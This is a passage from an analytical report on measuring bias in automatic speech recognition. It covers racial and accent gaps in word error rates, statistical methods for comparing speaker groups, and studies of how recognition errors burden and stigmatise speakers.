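The averages understate how often the systems failed completely. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, the systems produced useless transcripts for 23% of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

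Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. Missing words could not explain the gap, because the systems' vocabularies included 98–99% of the words that each group used. The Black speakers' sentences did not seem harder to predict either. Three public language models predicted them slightly better on average, although GPT-2 gave "he a pastor" a much lower probability than "he's a pastor". The team also compared 206 phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. The words were the same, so the remaining difference had to come mainly from how the systems handled the sound.

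Koenecke and colleagues describe the gap on these phrases as equally large, which is true of the ratio between the error rates, but the difference fell from 16 percentage points to about 10. Phrases that both groups happened to say also leave out most of the grammar that distinguishes African American English. The test is good evidence that pronunciation alone can cause a large gap, but grammar could still add to it, as Mojarad and Tang's results on sentences like "she happy" suggest.

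The two groups also lived on opposite sides of the country, and the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004. But error rates rose with the number of dialect features per word, and they were similar at the two Californian sites, which are very different places. Region and recording equipment therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap.

### Defining groups and matching recordings

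The audit took its groups from existing interview collections, which is the cheapest approach. An evaluator starting from scratch must decide who belongs in which group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) argues that race and gender are social categories rather than fixed properties of a person, so guessing them from someone's appearance can be inaccurate and imposes a label. It is better to ask people how they identify. Common Voice, a public collection of volunteer recordings, invites contributors to describe their own accent, gender and age. Fair-Speech also covers ethnicity and socio-economic status, according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026).

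Speakers should also help choose the categories on offer. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, criticise a dataset whose "Asian" dialect category combines people from South and East Asia. Speakers from either region would probably have objected to this grouping if they had been consulted.

Evaluators should check that the groups they compare are otherwise similar. The Fair-Speech paper reported that men had twice the error rate of women and explained the gap by earlier findings about men's speech. Herron and colleagues note that the men in that dataset were also far more likely to be African American than the women, so some of the apparent gender gap may be a racial one. They also suggest comparing groups of middle-aged speakers. Voices change little in middle age, so if the groups' scores clearly differ, something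 other than age probably differs between them.

Matching can require discarding a lot of data; Koenecke and colleagues dropped about half of their usable clips to get comparable groups. Too much matching can also remove part of the problem under study. If poorer speakers tend to have older phones and noisier homes, a test that matches recordings for noise will show how well the recogniser handles their voices, but it will underestimate how often it fails for them in practice. Having everyone read the same text likewise isolates pronunciation and removes dialect grammar. An evaluator with enough recordings can report both the matched and the unmatched comparison.

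Comparing groups across datasets is even riskier. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) compares groups only within each dataset, because differences between datasets may affect the scores more than the speakers' backgrounds do.

Barocas and colleagues distinguish between exploratory evaluations, which look for possible differences, and confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis fixed beforehand and must account for everything else that could affect the result. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory. The distinction matters when a report lists 20 groups and highlights the one with the worst score.

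### Gap, ratio or worst group

The gap between groups' error rates, the ratio between them and the worst group's error rate can rank the same systems differently. In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), Patel, Hutiri and colleagues tested Dutch recognisers on five groups talking to a machine: native children, teenagers and older adults, and non-native teenagers and adults. They calculated the average gap relative to adult native speakers in phone conversations, and again relative to whichever of the five groups had the lowest error rate.

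| System | Native adults (phone) | Best of the five groups | Worst of the five groups | Average gap to native adults | Average gap to best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23.7% | 38.6% | 59.4% | 25.5 points | 13.2 points |
| Trained with altered copies of the recordings | 19.9% | 26.4% | 54.4% | 21.5 points | 18.7 points |
| Whisper small | 54.1% | 40.6% | 73.1% | 1.6 points | 18.9 points |

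The second system had a lower error rate than the first for all five groups. Its gap to native adults shrank, but its gap to the best group grew because native teenagers improved the most. Whisper small had almost no gap to native adults, but only because it got more than half of their words wrong too. A buyer who chose the system with the smallest gap to native adults would get the one that performed worst for every group in the table.

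Patel and colleagues recommend reporting the relative gap to the best group, along with the median and spread of error rates. The second system's relative gap is about twice the first's (0.71 against 0.34), even though every group did better with the second system. Publishing every group's error rate is safer, since readers can then work out the gaps and ratios.

If a report needs one headline number, the worst group's error rate is the best candidate, because a developer can't improve it by making the recogniser worse for everyone else. But chance can inflate it. If 22 groups of ten speakers all have a true error rate of 20%, and individuals typically differ from the average by 15 points, the worst-scoring group will still show an error rate of about 29% on average. Evaluators can avoid this by using half of the speakers to identify the worst group and the other half to measure its error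 rate.

Some researchers include fairness in the main score. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes the Fairness Adjusted ASR Score, which adds a penalty for group differences to WER so that leaderboards can rank systems by the combined score. But a system with a low enough average WER can still rank well while serving one group badly, as it can when ranked by WER alone.

### Counting speakers instead of clips

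As with tests for invented text, many clips from a few people say little about a group. Herron and colleagues therefore recommend averaging each speaker's clips first and then averaging across speakers:

Group error rate = average over speakers of (average WER of that speaker's clips)

Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, go further with a statistical model, a mixed-effects Poisson regression. In outline, it predicts the number of errors in each clip:

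Expected errors = words in the clip × exp(group effect + speaker effect + effects of other traits)

The speaker effect allows for some people being harder to recognise than others, whatever their group. The model can also adjust for other traits, such as age, gender or noise, without discarding clips. If group B's effect is 0.69 higher than group A's, B's error rate is exp(0.69) ≈ 2 times A's, with everything else equal.

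Liu and colleagues tested the model on simulated data in which two groups had the same true error rate. With 100 speakers per group and large differences between speakers, the usual method, which treats clips as independent, found a statistically significant gap in 42.6% of runs. The model found one in 5.2%, close to the expected 5%.

They then compared men and women on the two test sets of LibriSpeech, which have 40 and 33 speakers. With the usual method, men had significantly fewer errors than women on the "clean" set (a ratio of 0.86) and significantly more on the "other" set (1.34). With the model, neither difference was significant, and the 95% intervals for the ratio were 0.67 to 1.14 and 0.93 to 1.76. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) applies a similar method to language models that take sound directly as input.

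The 2020 audit appears to have the same weakness, since its standard errors of about 0.4 points are plausible only if every clip is treated as independent. If individual speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of about 15 points, the standard error of the gap between groups of 73 and 42 speakers would be roughly 3 points. The 16-point gap is still far too large to be due to chance. Comparisons between the audit's cities, one of which had only 13 speakers, are much less certain.

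Herron and colleagues also show how many speakers a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ between two groups, when speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of σ, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

With σ = 15 points, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group, and a 5-point gap takes about 140. Longer recordings of each person help only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between people. Dividing speakers by two races, two genders and three age bands gives 12 groups, which would need 420 speakers even for a 10-point gap.

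Small communities will rarely have that many. If ten speakers average 30%, the true average for their group could easily lie between 19% and 41%. The same caution applies to the 12 people with global aphasia in the aphasia audit. Researchers can still publish such results with their intervals, as long as they don't treat "no significant difference" as evidence that the system is fair. Leaving out extreme speakers, which Herron and colleagues suggest can make sense in small groups, would be a mistake for minoritised speakers, because the person with the highest error rate may be the one whose speech is furthest from the training data.

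### Whether the gaps are closing

The systems in the 2020 audit are long out of date, so its results can't show whether better models have solved the problem. Metzger and colleagues tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on four collections of accented English, split into eight test sets. In each set they compared a standard accent, from the United States or southern England, with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

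The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of these, with British and Irish accents, it grew again with each of the latest releases. With only 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a slow improvement could have gone undetected. The results do rule out gaps closing reliably as models get larger.

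The largest change was for people who speak English with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language. On short sentences written for hearing tests, their error rate was 65 percentage points higher with Meta's MMS, the next system by release date, than with a Whisper model. The two systems come from different companies, so the change would not have affected anyone who kept using Whisper. But a developer who switched to MMS, perhaps because it covers more languages, could have made an app useless for these speakers.

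Metzger and colleagues also measured the average setback when a later system does worse than an earlier one. On the same sentences, it was 14.1 points for Nkore accents and 2.7 points for standard US English. The worst-served accent had larger setbacks than the standard one in all eight sets, and the difference was significant in six. Some of this difference is expected because they picked the accents with the highest error rates, which are more likely to include bad results by chance. But chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of this size.

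Their explanation is that developers test what the usual benchmarks contain. In the developers' technical reports, only 12 of 61 evaluations considered accent diversity, while standard US English was always included. Developers would therefore notice a drop in quality for standard US English before release, but might miss one for Nkore accents.

Newer systems that answer spoken questions directly have gaps too. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of comprehension questions correctly when a General American voice asked them and 88.1% when the voice had a Mandarin accent. The gap is only 5.7 points, but the Mandarin-accented voice received 1.9 times as many wrong answers, close to the ratio of word errors in the 2020 audit. The voices were synthetic, so the gap for real speakers could differ.

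### Whether other metrics show group differences better

The choice of metric may also affect whether a group difference appears. In a third paper called *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) ran four open recognisers on about 185,000 recordings from five datasets, including speech from people with dysarthria and aphasia. They then used a regression to test how well they could predict each of six metrics from the recogniser, the dataset, the recording's noise and length, and the speaker's age, sex, first language and speech condition.

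These factors explained 4% of the variation in WER and 1.2% in CER, compared with 29% in the embedding error rate, which works like WER but penalises a substitution less when the two words have similar meanings. The sentence-level score SemDist was also more sensitive to speakers' traits than WER. Cheng and colleagues conclude that WER hides the burden on speakers for whom recognisers work badly.

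The results support a weaker conclusion. The 29% includes differences between recognisers and datasets as well as between speakers. Two metrics that only count words but cannot exceed 100% also reacted more strongly than WER, so comparing meanings is probably not the only reason for a stronger reaction. Because WER can exceed 100%, a few clips in which a recogniser repeats itself dozens of times can add enough noise to hide the effect of a speaker's accent.

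A metric that varies with speakers' traits doesn't necessarily show a disadvantage. In this study, the clips from non-native speakers came out as comparatively easy, the reverse of what most studies find, possibly because the non-native speakers in one of the datasets all read the same short passage aloud. Calculating a meaning-based score for each group alongside WER makes sense, but there is little evidence yet that it measures the gap between groups more accurately. Gaps also depend on the reference transcript, as the recordings of people with aphasia showed.

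### Reading the errors

Results by group show who has a problem but not what causes it. In *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, Markl and Lai (2021) argued that evaluators should separate results by group, read the errors, and consider who uses the transcripts and for what. Their examples come from running Google's service on 13 audio diaries that residents of Edinburgh and the surrounding area recorded during the COVID-19 pandemic.

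Speakers of Scottish English had both the lowest error rate (20.9%) and the highest (88.9%). The six Scottish speakers averaged about 46%, but only one of them, at 46.4%, was close to that average. The man with the 88.9% error rate used Scots words and made many false starts, while people who seemed to be reading from notes had lower error rates.

Reading the transcripts showed some of the causes. The service often wrote "ah" or "of" when Scottish speakers said "I" or "I've". One speaker ended "cat" with a glottal stop instead of a clear "t", and the service wrote "car". It also swapped verb tenses, producing sentences that looked fine but were wrong. The missing hesitations also mattered to the social scientists who wanted to study the diaries, because hesitations can reveal how someone feels about a topic.

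An evaluator can make this kind of reading systematic in four steps:

1. List the features of the variety with linguists and people who speak it.
2. Mark every place in the recordings where a feature could occur, and whether the speaker used it.
3. Compare the error rate on words with the feature and on similar words without it.
4. Read the errors to see which ones change the meaning.

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes a study of four ethnic varieties of English in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. White speakers had the lowest error rates, followed by speakers of African American English, Yakama English and Chicano English. The paper reports that research of this kind traces such differences to particular features of pronunciation and grammar. Developers can use these features to decide which recordings to collect, which they could not do from the gap between two groups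 alone.

A British study shows why accent features can be more informative than group names. In *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*, Hung, Cardoso and colleagues tested Google's speech-to-text service on ten men, two speakers of each of five varieties, who all gave the same scripted answers to interview questions. Phoneticians checked two answers per man for 61 accent features and calculated how many of the possible features he used. The team also measured how fast each man spoke.

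| Variety | Status | WER of the two speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Urban West Yorkshire English | Marginalised | 9%, 10% |
| Estuary English | Marginalised | 12%, 22% |
| Multicultural London English | Marginalised | 15%, 31% |
| General Northern English | Not marginalised | 11%, 18% |
| Received Pronunciation | Not marginalised | 16%, 18% |

The error rate averages 16.5% for the marginalised varieties and 15.8% for the others, so a comparison by status would find almost no difference. Speech rate mattered more. Across the ten men, the correlation between slower speech and a lower error rate is about 0.78, and the Yorkshire speakers talked the slowest. But in each of the two southern marginalised varieties, the two men spoke at similar speeds, and the one who used more accent features had about twice the error rate.

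Hung and colleagues conclude that accent bias remains after accounting for speech rate. That is plausible, but ten men are too few to separate the effects of speed, accent and individual voice. The study is more useful as a warning that almost any ranking can appear with only two speakers per variety, and that a group can seem well served because its members in the test happened to speak slowly.

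### What group comparisons miss

Error rates often vary within a group of speakers. In the 2020 audit, the average error rate was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, while white men and women had similar rates (21% and 17%). Among Black speakers, the median was 38% in Princeville but 20% in Rochester, about the same as for the white speakers in Sacramento. The Rochester speakers also used far fewer features of African American English per word than the Princeville speakers. According to Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, early research on African American English concentrated on urban working-class Black men, but later work has found wide variation by gender, region and age. A test based on the early research could miss many of the dialect's speakers.

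Race is a poor stand-in for a way of speaking. Some Black Americans do not speak African American English, and averaging them with those who do makes the gap for the dialect's speakers look smaller than it is. But evaluators who measure only linguistic features can't tell whether a service disadvantages a group that already faces discrimination. Barocas and colleagues make a similar defence of social categories, which shape people's lives even though they are not natural facts. It is best to record both where possible, since linguistic features help evaluators find the cause of a gap and social categories help them see whom it harms.

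Two groups that both have a WER of 10% may not be harmed equally, because one group's errors may be mostly in fillers and the other's in names and the word "not". The same mistake can also affect people differently. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), African American participants felt othered when voice technology failed them, an effect that differences in error rates don't measure.

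Disaggregated evaluation requires information that people may have good reasons to withhold. Barocas and colleagues warn that a dataset that labels people by group can itself be harmful, and that some people may not want the evaluation to take place, whatever its benefits. A voice is hard to anonymise, and a recording labelled with a rare dialect, an age band and a town may identify the speaker to everyone who lives there. Groups this small also have too few speakers to give a precise error rate, so the most detailed breakdowns are both the riskiest for privacy and the least reliable.

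Evaluators can reduce the risk by making every question optional, storing the answers separately from the recordings, and publishing results only for groups above a minimum size. A minimum size protects people in small groups, but it also removes their results from the report. The speakers themselves should decide whether to accept that loss before anyone records them.

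## Measuring what recognition errors cost the speaker

Error rates by group measure how often a recogniser gets each group's speech wrong, but not how those errors affect the speakers. Suppose a woman asks her phone to call her cousin Chiamaka, and the phone can't find the name. She repeats it more slowly, then tries again in the accent she uses at work, and the call goes through. If a test scores only the last attempt, the WER is zero. Scoring all three attempts raises the WER, but the figure still doesn't reflect that she had to change how she pronounces her cousin's name.

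Other harms to the speaker don't show up in recordings. Someone who gives up and types the message produces no more audio to score. Some of the Aboriginal interviewees in Australia described blaming themselves. When other people read the text, as with captions, they may think less of the speaker because of the software's mistakes. Evaluators can learn about these harms only by observing people or asking them.

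### Diaries and surveys

Mengesha and colleagues ran a diary study with 30 African Americans, chosen from 1,865 people screened. For two weeks, participants logged their uses of voice technology as they happened, filmed short videos and re-enacted a bad experience. Twenty-eight had changed the way they talk to get better results. Participants felt othered when the technology failed them, and errors left 23 frustrated, about half angry and ten anxious. Most blamed the technology, but five blamed themselves.

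The figure of 28 out of 30 doesn't apply to African Americans in general, because Mengesha and colleagues chose only people who had experienced errors and believed that the way they speak caused the errors. Such people are the most likely to change their speech. The diary's main strength is that people described failures soon after they happened, while they still remembered the details.

*This Wasn't Made for Me*, by Siyu Liang and Alicia Beckford Wassink of the University of Washington, is a more recent study with more participants. Between July 2023 and August 2025, their team recruited 494 people at four US sites and kept the 215 who had the right background and answered nearly all the questions. These were mostly Black Americans in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, mostly Caribbean Hispanic people in Miami Beach, and mostly Native Americans in Tucson.

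| Answer | Atlanta (86) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) | All (215) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice technology doesn't seem to consider my cultural, ethnic or racial background | 44.2% | 52.5% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| I feel self-conscious about how I speak to it | 17.4% | 36.1% | 25.6% | 44.0% | 27.4% |
| I repeat what I said | 87.2% | 75.4% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| I just stop using it | 47.7% | 36.1% | 55.8% | 80.0% | 49.8% |
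| I would give voice samples to improve it | 61.9% | 85.2% | 88.1% | 76.0% | 75.5% |

On the questionnaire used outside Atlanta, which listed more ways of coping, about seven in ten people said they spoke louder or slowed down, and two-thirds said they enunciated more. Several people said they knew the technology was at fault but blamed themselves anyway. One person in Atlanta wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". A Tucson participant said they always wondered what they were doing wrong, and never thought in the moment that the device might need fixing.

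Speakers had some influence on the questions. Wassink wrote the first version of the questionnaire and revised it with a researcher experienced in community-based design. They then took it to the Seattle Black Community Advisory Board, whose members commented on its wording, content and impact, and on how well the project fitted the board's own work on fair technology. The team revised the questionnaire in response. The board advised on the questionnaire but did not control it, and a Black advisory board in Seattle could not speak for the Native American participants in Tucson.

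### What the survey can support

The survey is good evidence that these harms happen in four quite different communities, but much weaker evidence of how common they are. The team recruited through flyers, online advertisements and word of mouth, and at places such as a conference of Black engineers and a university campus. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond, and people who agree to a study of voice technology are probably more willing than others to give voice samples. Nobody knows how much the 215 respondents differ from the rest of their communities.

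The survey also had no comparison group of people who speak the dominant variety of English, so although it describes harm, it doesn't measure a gap between groups. Those speakers repeat themselves to voice assistants too, and 82.8% could be far above their rate or only a little above it.

The figure for stopping needs the most care. Liang and Wassink describe it as complete discontinuation, but "I just stop using it" was one of several ways of dealing with a problem that people could tick, alongside "Repeat what I said". Some may have meant they put the phone down and tried again the next day. Everyone in the sample also reported using voice technology regularly, which seems unlikely if half of them had quit for good. A better measure would be a count of the answers to a separate open question, which asked which devices people had stopped using and why.

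Differences between the sites are also uncertain. Atlanta used an earlier version of the questionnaire that listed more challenges, which may partly explain why fewer people there ticked each one. In Tucson, 80% means 20 of 25 people, and even if they had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 59% to 93%.

### What errors do to the user

An experiment can show whether errors cause these feelings, because researchers decide who encounters errors. *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023) reports one such experiment, and its title refers to the small everyday slights that people of colour experience. The researchers recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who used voice technology at least several times a week, and told them that they were testing a new voice assistant. In fact, a researcher on the video call played prepared replies in a synthetic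 voice. Half the participants, chosen at random, got one wrong reply out of 14, and the other half got five. Everyone in the same half got the same errors, however they spoke.

Afterwards participants filled in established psychological questionnaires. In one, they rated how strongly they felt each of 60 emotions. Another has nine statements about self-consciousness, such as "Right now I am concerned about what other people think of me". Two more measure self-esteem, one as an individual and the other in relation to the groups a person belongs to.

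Black participants who got five errors were significantly more self-conscious than those who got one. They also had lower self-esteem on both questionnaires and fewer positive feelings. White participants were largely unaffected, except for a drop in individual self-esteem that was smaller than Black participants'. The average ratings of the assistant follow the same pattern (higher is better).

| Participants | One wrong reply in 14 | Five wrong replies in 14 | Change |
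|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.30 | 4.46 | −0.84 |
| White | 4.77 | 5.06 | +0.29 |

The fall among Black participants is nearly one standard deviation, a large effect. The small rise among white participants could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). Black participants' ratings also varied more than twice as much after five errors as after one, so the errors probably bothered some people a great deal and others hardly at all.

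If this result holds up, errors would still harm Black and white users unequally even if error rates were the same. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that a misunderstanding reminds Black users of stereotypes about how they speak and of times people have treated them similarly, while white users are more likely to blame something external. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but didn't test it.

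The effect may be smaller than the study found. Each combination of race and error rate had only about 27 people, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. The team based the higher error rate on the 35% WER that the 2020 audit found for Black speakers, but a 35% WER doesn't mean that 35% of an assistant's replies are wrong. In Apple's study of people who stutter, the intent error rate was only 18% at a WER of 49%. Five wrong replies in 14 is therefore probably worse than most people experience. The questionnaires also covered only the minutes after one session. And because the team recruited by race, we can't tell from this study whether speakers of African American English react differently from other Black Americans.

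### What errors do to the speaker's reputation

In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) tested whether viewers think less of a speaker when the subtitles are wrong. They took one-minute clips from four talks that South Asian men had given in India and replaced the sound with a synthetic voice, once in an Indian accent and once in an American one. Each of the 207 US participants watched two clips in the same accent, one with accurate subtitles and one with errors. Google Meet had made these errors on the same clips, with an average WER of 31%. Participants then rated the speaker and the content from 1 to 5.

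| Rating | Accurate subtitles | Subtitles with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Content, American accent | 4.26 | 3.80 |
| Content, Indian accent | 4.21 | 3.87 |

After allowing for differences between viewers, the errors lowered ratings of the speaker by about 0.45 points (95% interval 0.29 to 0.61) and of the content by about 0.34 (0.19 to 0.49). Viewers found the speaker less clear and less knowledgeable, even though they could hear every word he said. People who read only the text would be even less likely to notice that the software was wrong. Checking the audio may not be enough because, as Harrington and colleagues warn, reading a transcript while listening changes what a person hears.

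Viewers penalised both accents about equally for bad subtitles. The harm would plausibly still be unequal, because people whose accents produce more recognition errors would be penalised more often. But the experiment compared only accurate subtitles with very bad ones, so it can't show how large the penalty would be at a WER of 10%. It also can't rule out that the penalty for one accent is 50% larger than for the other. The team made the American voices from recordings of Indian speakers, so the voices may not have sounded fully American, and viewers in a preliminary test noticed only a small difference between the accents.

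An earlier experiment by Seoyoung Kim and colleagues found that caption errors did not affect how people saw the speaker. Kadoma and colleagues think they found an effect because they kept the speaker's face and gestures constant, whereas the earlier study compared different speakers. This is a reasonable explanation, but it still leaves one experiment that found an effect and one that didn't. Kadoma and colleagues also didn't ask whether viewers blamed the speaker or the software.

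### Counting the extra work

Research on people's experiences often only describes them. To compare two products, or two versions of one, evaluators need numbers collected in the same way each time. These five measures would cover most of the burden that recognition errors place on the speaker.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Attempts per completed task | All attempts, including those at tasks people gave up on / tasks completed |
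| Time to repair | Time from an error until the speaker has what they asked for |
| Altered-speech share | Turns in which the speaker changed how they talk / all turns |
| Abandonment | Tasks given up / tasks started, and people who quit / people who started |
| Change in feeling | Score on a short questionnaire after use − score before use |

Counting attempts properly requires recordings from real use. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put an Amazon smart speaker in each of 15 homes of older Americans for four weeks. A recorder beside each speaker switched on with its blue light and ran until ten seconds after the light went out. They collected 2,552 turns, each a request and a reply, labelled every error and noted whether the next attempt fixed it. About a quarter of the turns (632) contained an error,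 and the next attempt fixed only about a quarter of those. One man made about a dozen requests trying to learn about Joe Biden's parents, and at one point the assistant misrecognised "Joe Biden's family" as "virus family" and read out facts about a virus.

Amazon's own logs would have missed some of this, because they often leave out requests the device never picked up and don't include what people mutter afterwards. Most participants were white, so the study is useful here for its method, not its error rates.

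The number of attempts per completed task can make an assistant look better when people give up on it. Suppose people try ten tasks with each of two assistants. With the first, they complete eight tasks on the first attempt and the other two on the fourth, which makes 16 attempts for ten completed tasks, or 1.6 each. With the second, they complete eight on the first attempt and give up on the other two after one failure, which makes ten attempts for eight completed tasks, or 1.25 each. The second assistant looks better even though two tasks were left undone. Evaluations should always report the share of tasks completed next to the number of attempts.

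Time to repair has the same problem, because a task that someone gave up on has no repair time. Leaving those tasks out makes a frustrating system look quick. A safer measure is the share of errors that people fixed within, say, one minute, with abandoned tasks counted as not fixed. Long breaks in the middle of a task would also distort an average, but not this share.

Neither measure catches errors that the speaker doesn't notice. If a dictated message loses the word "not" and the speaker sends it, the task counts as one attempt with no repair. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which sorts failed conversations with AI systems by whether the user reacted, treats the unnoticed ones as the most dangerous. In the older adults' homes, people reacted to about 80% of the breakdowns, so even in spoken exchanges a count of retries would miss some of them. Evaluators should check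 a sample of apparently successful tasks against the recordings.

These numbers also describe the whole product, not just the recogniser. Only 154 of the 632 errors in the homes were speech errors, such as a request that the assistant misrecognised or missed. In 406 cases it captured the words correctly but failed to act on them properly. For example, it often didn't treat "thank you" as a signal to stop a reminder ringing. Both kinds of failure affect users, but a developer who wants to improve the recogniser has to label the causes, as Mahmood and colleagues did.

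### Detecting changed speech

Accommodation is the sociolinguistic term for adjusting one's speech to the listener. With a voice assistant, only the human adjusts, which Liang and Wassink describe as invisible labour. One of their Gulf Coast participants compared it to "talking to a foreigner".

Evaluators can measure how speakers adapt their speech to a device by asking them after each request whether they changed anything, or by having listeners from the same community compare the request with the person's speech to a friend. They can also use acoustic measurements. In an experiment described in a news release from AIP Publishing, 19 Black adults who had had trouble with voice technology imagined talking to an assistant, to someone they knew and to a stranger, and researchers compared their speaking rate and pitch. Imagined conversations are easy to control, but people may speak differently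 when they want a real device to work.

Surveys usually count the people who have ever altered their speech for a device, so someone who did it once counts the same as someone who does it at every request. Counting the turns in which people alter their speech fixes this. But many people use their "device voice" from the first attempt, so a program that compares the first attempt with the second would find no change. Each person's turns therefore need to be compared with a sample of their ordinary speech.

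Speakers can also change their speech after a recognition error without losing dialect features. Most people slow down for a human who has misheard them. Earlier research that Mengesha and colleagues describe found that speakers lengthen their vowels after a recognition error, which is not a regional dialect feature. Evaluators should therefore count dropped dialect features separately from louder or slower speech.

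### People who have given up

Abandonment distorts every other measure because the people a system serves worst are the first to leave. Suppose 100 people start using an assistant equally often. It fails on 50% of requests from 40 of them and on 5% of requests from the other 60, for an overall failure rate of 23%. If 30 of the 40 quit, the rate among the remaining 70 people is 11.4%. The failure rate in the company's logs will have fallen by about half, although the assistant hasn't improved for anyone.

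The remedy is to recruit a fixed group at the start, keep everyone in the results and contact those who stop, because they may not come back by themselves. Liang and Wassink cite a 2022 study by Bettina Pospisil and colleagues in which about 76% of people who found the effort and worries excessive said they would never return to voice assistants.

Even a complete count of people who stop using a device doesn't show why they stopped. Some don't need it or worry about privacy, so evaluators have to ask for the reason. A low abandonment rate doesn't always mean the recogniser works well, because someone whose dysarthria also makes typing difficult may have no alternative. Liang and Wassink report that Gulf Coast participants were the least likely to say they stopped but expressed the most self-blame. They may have kept using the technology because they thought the errors were their own fault.

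### Questionnaires before and after use

Long questionnaires suit a laboratory but not a phone, where evaluators can instead ask for a single rating after each task. In *Different Types of Voice User Interface Failures* (2020), 30 people rated their frustration from 1 to 5 after each of three voice tasks. Because a task could include several kinds of failure, its rating couldn't show which one had caused the frustration. Evaluators who shorten an established questionnaire should test the short version against the full one, because the two may not measure the same thing.

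Asking people about their mood both before and after they use a system accounts for those who arrive in a bad mood. But mood also changes because a session is long or a researcher is watching, so a change after using one system is weak evidence about that system on its own. A better design assigns each person at random to one of two systems, or has each person use both in random order, and compares the changes in mood.

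Self-reported frustration can also fall over months while the number of errors stays the same, because people get used to a system and stop expecting better. A Miami Beach participant in Liang and Wassink's survey described telling themselves to relax because the system was still learning. Measuring behaviour at the same time, such as attempts per task, helps show whether the system improved or users lowered their expectations.

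The wording of an error message also affects how users respond. Wenzel and colleagues recount research by Andrea Cuadra's team in which users responded better to an assistant that admitted its own mistake than to one that said "Sorry, I didn't get that". *Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024) recommends designing assistants to spare people self-blame. This is worthwhile, but it also lets a developer raise the scores without the assistant recognising any more words.

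### Are feelings too subjective to rank systems?

Feelings vary with mood, personality and past experience, but an experiment with random assignment and enough participants can still reveal an effect that isn't due to chance. The two experiments are therefore a partial answer to the objection, which many engineers would raise, that feelings are too subjective to rank systems. WER also depends on judgement, since somebody has to decide what belongs in the reference transcript.

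The objection is much stronger for small differences between products. Judging by how much individual ratings varied in the subtitle experiment, detecting a true difference of 0.1 points between two captioning systems would take nearly 600 viewers who each watched both. A WER comparison can detect small differences at almost no cost. Ratings can also rank systems in the wrong order. If only white participants had rated the two assistants in Wenzel and colleagues' experiment, the one with five times as many errors would have scored slightly higher.

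Feelings therefore make a poor main score for ranking systems. WER or a count of critical errors should come first, and attempts per task and abandonment can separate systems with similar scores. Questionnaires are more useful for checking whether a ranking holds for the people concerned. Teleki and colleagues similarly propose pairing every aggregate metric with at least one evaluation in which affected communities help to define success.

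An evaluator can judge whether a system meets a minimum standard for a group of speakers without making fine distinctions. If a third of the speakers give up on ordinary tasks, or most have to put on another accent to be understood, the evaluator can see that something is wrong without testing a second system or a group of white speakers. Small samples are also less of a problem when failures are this frequent. The speakers themselves should decide how much extra effort is too much.

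Surveys need to ask the right question, though. Liang and Wassink asked people how often they expect voice technology to understand them, and just over half chose "often", which the questionnaire defined as 75% of the time. An assistant that failed on one request in four, as the one in the older adults' homes did, would meet that expectation. After years of being misunderstood, people may expect much worse performance than they would accept if they had a choice.

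## Reporting results and deciding whether a system is good enough

One system can score better than another on some of the measures in this report and worse on others, and a buyer still has to choose between them. In the invented example below, a clinic wants software to transcribe patients' phone messages, and some of its patients speak a minoritised dialect. The clinic has tested two systems on the same 1,000 clips.

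| Measure (invented figures) | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| WER, all speakers | 8% | 11% |
| Names transcribed correctly | 61% | 84% |
| Clips with invented text | 9 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 |
| WER of the worst-served group | 31% | 19% |

A clinic that looks only at WER will choose P. It will then get more than a third of the names wrong.

### Adding the scores up

The obvious way to use all four measures is a weighted sum. The clinic turns each one into an error percentage, so that P gets 39% of names wrong and invents text in 0.9% of clips, and decides how much each should count:

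Score = w₁ × WER + w₂ × names wrong + w₃ × clips with invented text + w₄ × WER of the worst-served group

The weights add up to 100%, and the lower score wins.

| Weight on WER | Weight on each other measure | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 11.0 | P |
| 85% | 5% | 10.3 | 11.1 | P |
| 60% | 13.3% | 14.3 | 11.3 | Q |
| 25% | 25% | 19.7 | 11.5 | Q |

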